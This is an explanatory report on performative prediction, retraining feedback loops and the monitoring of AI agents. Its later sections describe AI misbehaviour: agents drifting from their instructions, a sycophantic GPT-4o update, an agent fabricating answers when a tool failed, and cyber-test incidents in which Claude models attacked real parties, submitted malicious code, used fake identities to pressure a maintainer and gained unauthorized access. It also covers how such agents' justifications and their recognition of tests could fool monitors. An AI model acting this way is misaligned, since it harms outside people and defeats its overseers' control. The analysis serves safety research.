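Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of this feedback, called performative prediction, in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain its main results. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution, D(θ), once people start using it. Retraining means finding the best model for the data that the current model produced:

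θ(next) = the θ′ that minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ)),

where Risk is the model's average loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. The ECMO model is an example, because once it predicts no survivors and there are none, retraining changes nothing.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. The best model would have the lowest risk on the data it produces, but operators can't see what data another model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

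Sometimes repeated retraining never settles on a stable prediction. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 15%, and treatment cuts one group's risk from 20% to 10%. If the model predicts 20%, the hospital treats the group, so the records show 10%. After retraining, the model predicts 10%, the hospital stops treating the group, and the risk returns to 20%. The next retraining starts the cycle again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) warns of this kind of miscalibration when a hospital replaces a score that already guides treatment.

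The cycle depends on the abrupt cutoff. Economists showed in the 1950s that if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction will come true after people learn of it. That doesn't guarantee that repeated retraining will find it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / L.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. L limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write β for L, but β has another meaning below.) In words, the model's influence on the data must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

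Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εL/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, at most about 3% of the distance remains after five rounds. If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed. The curvature assumption generally fails for neural networks, so the theorem doesn't directly cover most modern AI systems.

### Hardt's stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the model's influence is strong. In the simplest version, the average outcome for a given case is

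αf* + βh,

where h is the deployed model's prediction and f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The numbers α and β give the strength of each. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality, and the prediction also matters because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

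If retraining finds the best prediction for the new data, each model f leads to the next by the rule

f(next) = αf* + βf.

When β is between −1 and 1, the model's prediction converges to αf* / (1 − β) with repeated retraining. At β = 0.8, this stable prediction is five times αf*, and each round of retraining removes a fifth of the remaining distance to it.

This example applies Hardt's equation to invented numbers. Quality contributes 2 minutes of watch time for video A and 1 minute for B, but the first model predicts 5 minutes for A and 15 for B.

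| Retraining rounds | A, predicted | A, observed | B, predicted | B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Stable point | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The better video overtakes the worse one at the fifth round. Removing about 90% of the starting error takes ten rounds, or two and a half years of quarterly retraining. With stronger feedback, such as β = 0.9, it would take 22 rounds, or five and a half years.

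A calibration monitor would register little of this error. At the start, the prediction for B is 10 minutes above its stable value but only 2 minutes above the observed watch time, because the high prediction makes people watch for longer. At β = 0.8, the gap between the prediction and the observed watch time is always a fifth of the gap between the prediction and its stable value. By Lorden's formula, a monitor would need about 25 times as many cases to detect the smaller gap as to detect the larger one.

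At the stable point, predictions match outcomes exactly, so the monitor finds no calibration error, even though 8 of A's 10 minutes come from the platform's own prediction. This could be harmless if the platform's only goal is to rank videos, but it would be terrible if the outcome were death. If illness alone contributed 4 percentage points to a group's risk and β were 0.8, the predicted and actual death rates would both settle at 20%.

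Operators may not have to wait for retraining to converge, because Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate β and the stable point. For A, the first three predictions are 5, 6 and 6.8. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so β is 0.8, and the signal's contribution is 6 − 0.8 · 5 = 2. This calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If outside conditions also drift, the ratio of the changes no longer gives β, so the method may fail in the situations drift monitoring is meant for.

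### When feedback is stronger still

At β = 1 there is no stable point, and the prediction for A rises by 2 minutes every round. When β is greater than 1, the predictions move away from the stable point faster and faster. At β = 1.2, the prediction for A goes from 5 minutes to 8, then 11.6, then 15.9.

Regularization can stop this. The operator adds a penalty, δ, for large predictions, which changes the rule to

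f(next) = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ).

Retraining now converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, each round again removes a fifth of the error, and the prediction for A settles at 6.7 minutes.

However, the observed watch time settles at 10 minutes, so the regularized model is permanently miscalibrated. A team that followed the usual routine would see the gap and recalibrate by multiplying every prediction by 1.5, which would exactly cancel the penalty. If the team did this after every retraining, the predictions would again grow without limit. This follows from Hardt's equations, though Hardt doesn't discuss recalibration. Under strong feedback, the two repairs that hospitals and lenders rely on can work against each other.

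If only the ranking matters, the operator can instead rescale the predictions to the same overall size after every round. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the stable signal's ranking for any positive β and almost any starting point.

### Whether the stable signal is the right one

Hardt's results are encouraging for retraining. In the long run, the starting model doesn't matter, so an error that came only from the original training data would disappear. The results hold even if the model's influence is much stronger than the signal and each release changes the mix of cases.

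Some of the assumptions are hard to meet, though. One is that each retraining finds the best prediction for the new data, but agents can keep an earlier goal through a second round of training. Another is that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data with its outcome. A lender that rejects everyone above a cutoff doesn't meet this assumption, because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid.

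The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every case. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and a β of 0.8, while another has a signal of 2 and a β of 0.5. Their stable predictions are 5 and 4, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's equations allow feedback strength to vary between cases, but the stable predictions then may not follow the order of the signals.

The larger problem for goal misgeneralization is that the stable signal is whatever affects the recorded outcome independently of the model. In the video example, that might be quality or a misleading title that keeps people watching. If the records for a CoinRun agent include only whether it finished each level, retraining could converge perfectly and still leave the agent ignoring the coin.

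### Better scores from changing the world

A model can score well by predicting people's behavior or by making their behavior easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, the replacement's risk after deployment is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well the new model fits current conditions. The part in brackets measures how much its score changes because the model has altered those conditions.

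Ordinary retraining isn't designed to reward a model for changing outcomes to match its predictions, because each round treats the current data as fixed. But operators can accidentally reward this when they choose between models. Suppose a lender tries two models on similar groups of borrowers, half of whom would default on an ordinary loan. The first model leads to ordinary loans, and its predictions are right half the time. The second leads to interest rates so high that 90% of the borrowers default, as it predicted. A lender that kept the more accurate model would keep the one that caused 40 extra defaults per 100 borrowers.

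The selection process favors such a model because its score includes the effects of its own predictions. The model doesn't need to plan or represent a goal for this to happen. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) derive conditions under which measured errors in this kind of loop shrink toward zero, though they tested the theory only on synthetic data.

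### Data from outside the loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that learn partly from labels produced by earlier versions. In one example, a set of photos shows twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more likely label will call everyone a nurse, and its labels will skew the next training set further towards nurses. Operators can limit this feedback by adding data that the model hasn't influenced.

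They prove that if each round adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the model, the total bias is at most

δ₀ · (m + k) / m,

where δ₀ is the most bias that one round of training can add. If people label a fifth of the new examples, the bias can reach five times δ₀ but no more, however many rounds follow.

The effect of retraining also depends on whether the operator keeps old data. Hardt analyzes language models that train on a mixture of real and model-generated text. If the operator discards earlier training sets and a fifth of each new one is real, ten rounds remove about 90% of the starting error. The same improvement takes on the order of 100,000 rounds if the operator keeps everything and a fifth of each addition is real. Adam and colleagues found that keeping old data helped, but their old data were correct. If the original data allowed the model to learn a wrong goal,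 keeping them would slow the repair.

Another option is to discard the data that feedback may have affected. In Adam and colleagues' 2022 tests, dropping every case the model had flagged worked best. More sophisticated methods for finding individual wrong labels did no better than chance on credit data. Colacci and colleagues dropped only flagged patients who hadn't deteriorated, and report that this may help.

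That approach has a drawback too. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without an alert, and alerts protect 3 of them. To remove those 3 misleading records, the hospital would have to discard the records of all 73 flagged patients who stayed well. The 27 flagged patients left in the data would all be ones who deteriorated, so the retrained model could greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients.

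### Leaving some patients without alerts

The most direct solution is to withhold the model's output for a random group of patients and measure its performance on them. Ansari and colleagues describe this as a perpetual or recurring randomized trial. It gives accurate results, but once a hospital relies on the model, those patients may receive worse care. Adam and colleagues (2020) doubt that clinics would accept randomized decisions, because similar patients could get different predictions.

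As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of patients die without alerts, the model predicts 70% of those deaths, and alerts prevent 10% of the deaths it predicts. A monitor would need about 1,100 patients without alerts to detect a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12%, as in the earlier example. About 110 of them would die, and alerts would have saved about eight of those. A hospital with 100 patients a day that withheld alerts from 5% of them would need 220 days to collect that many. Withholding alerts from a larger share would give an answer sooner but put more patients at risk each day.

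Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomizing whole units or hospitals instead. Such trials can be costly or unethical, and they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Another possibility is to build models that predict what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment, but these ideally need data from randomized trials too.

Ansari and colleagues propose a method that doesn't withhold anything. It estimates how much the model changed the overall rate of bad outcomes, then corrects the measured performance:

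real precision = observed precision − (effect of the model / share of patients flagged).

In the example of 1,000 patients, treatment prevented 15 bad outcomes, so the average effect is −0.015 per patient. The model flagged 10% of patients, and the observed precision was 15%. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.015 / 0.1 = 0.30, which is the correct precision. In practice, the hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from its records, and it can't test whether it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient.

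Some checks are easier to carry out. If the model affects care only through its alerts, outcomes among unflagged patients are unaffected, so a hospital can measure how often the model is right when it raises no alarm. Adam and colleagues' 2022 study suggests taking a random sample of patients and asking clinicians for their opinion before and after they see the prediction. This measures the model's influence on their judgment and leaves no one untreated, but it takes up clinicians' time and can't show what would have happened under different care.

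A lender can create the equivalent of an untreated group by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approved 1,000 of them, it would find out after a year or more whether its model had been wrong about them. If the model had been right and 30% defaulted, the lender would lose money on 300 loans, and 300 people would have debts they couldn't repay.

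## Is this fast enough for AI agents?

A monitor that runs monthly or even daily can miss an entire shift in an AI agent's work, because the agent's actions change what it encounters next. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 3, it has to do without that file from step 4 onward. The problem can begin and do its damage within a task that lasts a few minutes. Hospitals have taken weeks or months to notice a degraded model, and lenders may wait a year or more for the outcomes they need. Monitoring and retraining would have to run far faster than this to protect against a wrong goal in an agent.

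### Shifts that build up within a task

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by calling software tools, such as a calculator or an address search. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its history, which contains the user's request and all the earlier actions and results. One odd result stays in that history and can affect every later decision. The researchers distinguish four kinds of shift:

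- In a query shift, users phrase their requests differently or leave out necessary information.
- In an action shift, the tools themselves change, for example in their names or functions.
- In an observation shift, the tools return something unfamiliar, such as an error or an empty result.
- In a domain shift, all of these change together, as when an agent that learned to look up addresses has to handle medical registrations.

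They trained a small language model on these tasks in two ways, imitation of correct solutions and reinforcement learning. Both versions succeeded almost every time when conditions stayed the same. The table shows how the imitation-trained model did on some of the hardest tests, and how it did when 30% of its training examples included disturbances.

| Change in the test | Ordinary training | Training with disturbances |
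|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | Accuracy falls 50 points | Accuracy falls 4 points |
| A tool's reply tells the agent to use a different tool | Accuracy falls 45 points | Accuracy falls 5 points |
| The agent must use tools in the opposite order | Accuracy falls 28 points | Accuracy falls 10 points |
| A necessary tool fails and nothing can replace it | Declines to answer in 0.2% of cases | Declines to answer in 99.6% of cases |

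Reinforcement learning generally produced a more adaptable agent, but it also did badly when the order of the tools changed. When a necessary tool failed, this agent typically acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward designed as if every problem had a solution. If they are right, this is a small case of goal misgeneralization, because "always give an answer" and "give a correct answer" had earned the same reward in training, and an unsolvable problem distinguishes them.

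The last column is encouraging for retraining, but the researchers had already diagnosed the failures when they designed the disturbances. Training only on unrecoverable errors taught the model to decline, but its accuracy still fell by 32 to 39 points in the other three tests. The model had only 7 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents.

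Errors have more time to accumulate in longer tasks. In the agent runs collected in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents took an average of 28 steps to fix a software problem and 33 to finish a task in a computer terminal, and some runs reached 200. If an agent had a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it never recovered from, it would fail 28% of 33-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks. Yet a reviewer who sampled single actions from agents that had not already made such a mistake would find that 99% were fine.

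Feedback within a task can also push a model toward harm without changing its weights. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described a language model that repeatedly rewrote social media posts to get more engagement, using its earlier posts as a guide. The posts became more engaging and more toxic. A team that checked the model for changes would have found none, and the next scheduled retraining would have come long after the posts went out.

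### Goal drift over long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructions as a task goes on. It differs from goal misgeneralization because the goal comes from the instructions rather than from training, and restarting the agent may be enough to restore that goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed each agent to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that pushed it toward the other goal. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its instructions. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

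Four models given a plain instruction to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 steps. When instructed to minimize emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A monitor that checked only for bad purchases would have missed much of the drift, because the mistake was failing to sell.

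When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the history doesn't seem to be the main cause. They suspect that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

Newer models drift less when they work alone. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction or struggled to correct it, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests. An agent that passes a drift test on its own may still go wrong when it inherits another agent's work.

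Correcting the agents' instructions can fail too. Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the agents' standing instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new one.

Current models can also lose a goal when software condenses a long history into a summary to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, describes a run in which Kimi-K3 correctly identified an objective on a rooftop. After the history was condensed, the model substituted a driving objective, and it later dropped the original goal from its summary. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does suggest an easy check, which is to compare each new summary with the original instructions.

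*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies accumulated history as one of three likely factors in goal drift among coding agents, along with environmental pressure and how well the instructions fit the model's values. An operator can limit this history by restarting an agent often, but retraining every few months does not help a run that is already going wrong.

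### How many wrong actions come before the first review

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and in 0.1% of them it meets a distinguishing case and does the wrong thing. People review a random 1% of its actions. The table compares this agent with one that works ten times as fast.

| | 10,000 actions a day | 100,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions per day | 10 | 100 |
| Average time until someone reviews a wrong action | 10 days | 1 day |
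| Wrong actions by then | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong actions in a 90-day retraining cycle | 900 | 9,000 |

If actions are reviewed at random, the average number of wrong actions by the time one is caught is 1 divided by the review rate, regardless of the agent's speed. That average is 100 at a 1% review rate and 10 at a 10% rate. The actual number varies widely. At a 1% rate, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 wrong actions all escape review, and a 5% chance that the first 300 or so do.

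An agent's speed matters again when the delay is measured in days rather than actions. If the team needs two days to confirm the error and stop the agent, the slower agent takes another 20 wrong actions in that time and the faster one takes another 200. Waiting for a fixed retraining date causes the same problem on a larger scale.

The retraining might also fail. In 90 days, reviewers would look at 9,000 of the slower agent's actions and find about nine wrong ones. That is 0.1%, well below the share of distinguishing cases that ordinary training needed in the maze games. The operator would have to find or create more cases like those nine.

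Averages also obscure irreversible actions, such as sending a customer database to a stranger, which a later review can't undo. If 1% of the wrong actions are irreversible, and reviewers see 1% of all actions, there is about a 50% chance that an irreversible action happens before anyone has reviewed a single wrong one. To cut that chance to 5%, people would have to review about 19% of all actions.

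It makes more sense to sort the actions by risk first. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 daily actions are payments, deletions or messages to outsiders. Someone could review all 50 before they take effect, which is half as many reviews as the 1% random sample requires. But someone has to list the dangerous kinds of action in advance, and an agent may find one that isn't on the list.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

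On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed what they said, including their doubts and impulsive plans. By April 27, user complaints and OpenAI's own observations had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

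OpenAI wrote on May 2 that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which used approval as a proxy for helpfulness. OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

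Here, further training on user data caused the problem and going back to the older model fixed it, which weakens the case for relying on regular retraining. Reverting was quick because OpenAI had a recent version without the fault, but it would not have fixed a wrong goal that every earlier version shared. ChatGPT also had an enormous number of users who could see the flattery, while nobody may be watching an agent that works overnight on a company's servers.

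### Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with tasks such as finding protected data on a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations.

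Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of those actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

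AISI took up to three days to detect the behavior, which began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, its security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The alert came from general security monitoring because the runs had no monitoring for this kind of behavior. Even a crude check might have been faster. Someone reading 12 of the 122 runs at random would have had about a two-thirds chance of seeing at least one of the 10 with unsanctioned actions. This assumes that the behavior had already started when they looked and that they recognized it, though malicious code and fake identities are fairly obvious.

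AISI first stopped the agents. It has since been adding real-time monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined one possible excuse for the attack, that the model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. They went back to a point just before the attack, edited the summary of the model's work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue with simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful and out of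 bounds. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

This looks much like goal misgeneralization, because the model stayed competent while it pursued the task past limits its developers wanted it to respect. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behavior may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't have the training details needed to tell whether it did.

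Other companies' tests also went wrong in 2026. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases involved different failures but had one in common: "they weren't being monitored." Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which a misconfigured test in January 2026 connected an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to the internet and the model gained unauthorized access to another organization's system. Anthropic found out in August, so the incident went unnoticed for far longer than AISI's.

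| Incident | Time to notice | Who or what noticed | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 3 days | Users and OpenAI staff | Changed the instructions, then reverted to the old model |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test, July 2026 | Up to 3 days | General security monitoring | Stopped all runs within an hour |
| Early Opus 4.6 in a test, January 2026 | About 7 months | A search of old records | Notified those affected and searched more records |

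Retraining was not the first response in any of these cases. It may well be the right long-term fix for a wrong goal, but OpenAI and AISI needed something that worked within hours.

### Why agents may be easier to monitor

An agent's work leaves a far more complete record than a patient's treatment does, so developers can recheck past decisions on a scale that no hospital could. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. AISI has also reviewed around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

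Records help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident because it overlooked a set in which the model had internet access.

Feedback can be quick, too. A coding agent's program passes or fails its tests within minutes. An operator can also require approval before an agent's decision takes effect, such as before a payment or a code submission goes through.

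Operators can also rerun an agent from a saved point with one fact changed, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. If the simulation is realistic, this largely avoids the difficulty hospitals have in telling a false alarm from a successful treatment.

Finally, developers release new models often, so a fix can arrive within months. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its assigned task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

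### Why the good results may mislead

That improvement might not hold outside tests. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better goals and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real tools.

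A low rate can also mean that the wrong action was too hard to carry out. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles. Mythos 5 mostly gave the same reason in the runs where it held back. If those obstacles disappeared, the rate could jump with no change in the model's goal, and a monitor tracking the rate would give no advance warning.

Monitoring real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, but real work may rarely involve serious conflicts between the task and its limits. Judging a run by its outcome can also be misleading. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls for benchmarks that include cases where the final answer looks successful although the agent broke a safety rule on the way. If Mythos 5's attack had led it to the protected data, the run would have counted as a success in a log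 of completed challenges.

Asking the agent about its goal is not a dependable substitute. In Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, the answers were useful because models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal. But in the replays of AISI's incident, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. This result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and actions when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

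Reading the agent's reasoning has limits too. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor evidence that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications can mislead a monitor, and note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

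Fast feedback is most useful for errors that a test can recognize, like a program that doesn't run, but an agent with the wrong goal can write a program that runs perfectly. Checking consequential actions before they take effect looks more promising than any of these signals, because the reviewer can judge the action itself without working out what the agent was trying to do.

### Reporting deadlines

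Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days. From January 2027, New York law will require them to report within 72 hours.

These deadlines start when a developer discovers or confirms an incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one, which was the slow part in all three incidents above. Under a 72-hour rule, a developer that took seven months to find a problem could still report it on time.

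Reporting an incident also doesn't stop the agent. If the slower agent in the earlier example kept running until the reporting deadline, it would take another 150 wrong actions in 15 days or 30 in 72 hours. The faster agent would take 1,500 or 300. The laws cover only the most serious cases, too. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a sycophantic chatbot or a failed attempt to plant malicious code might never have to be reported.
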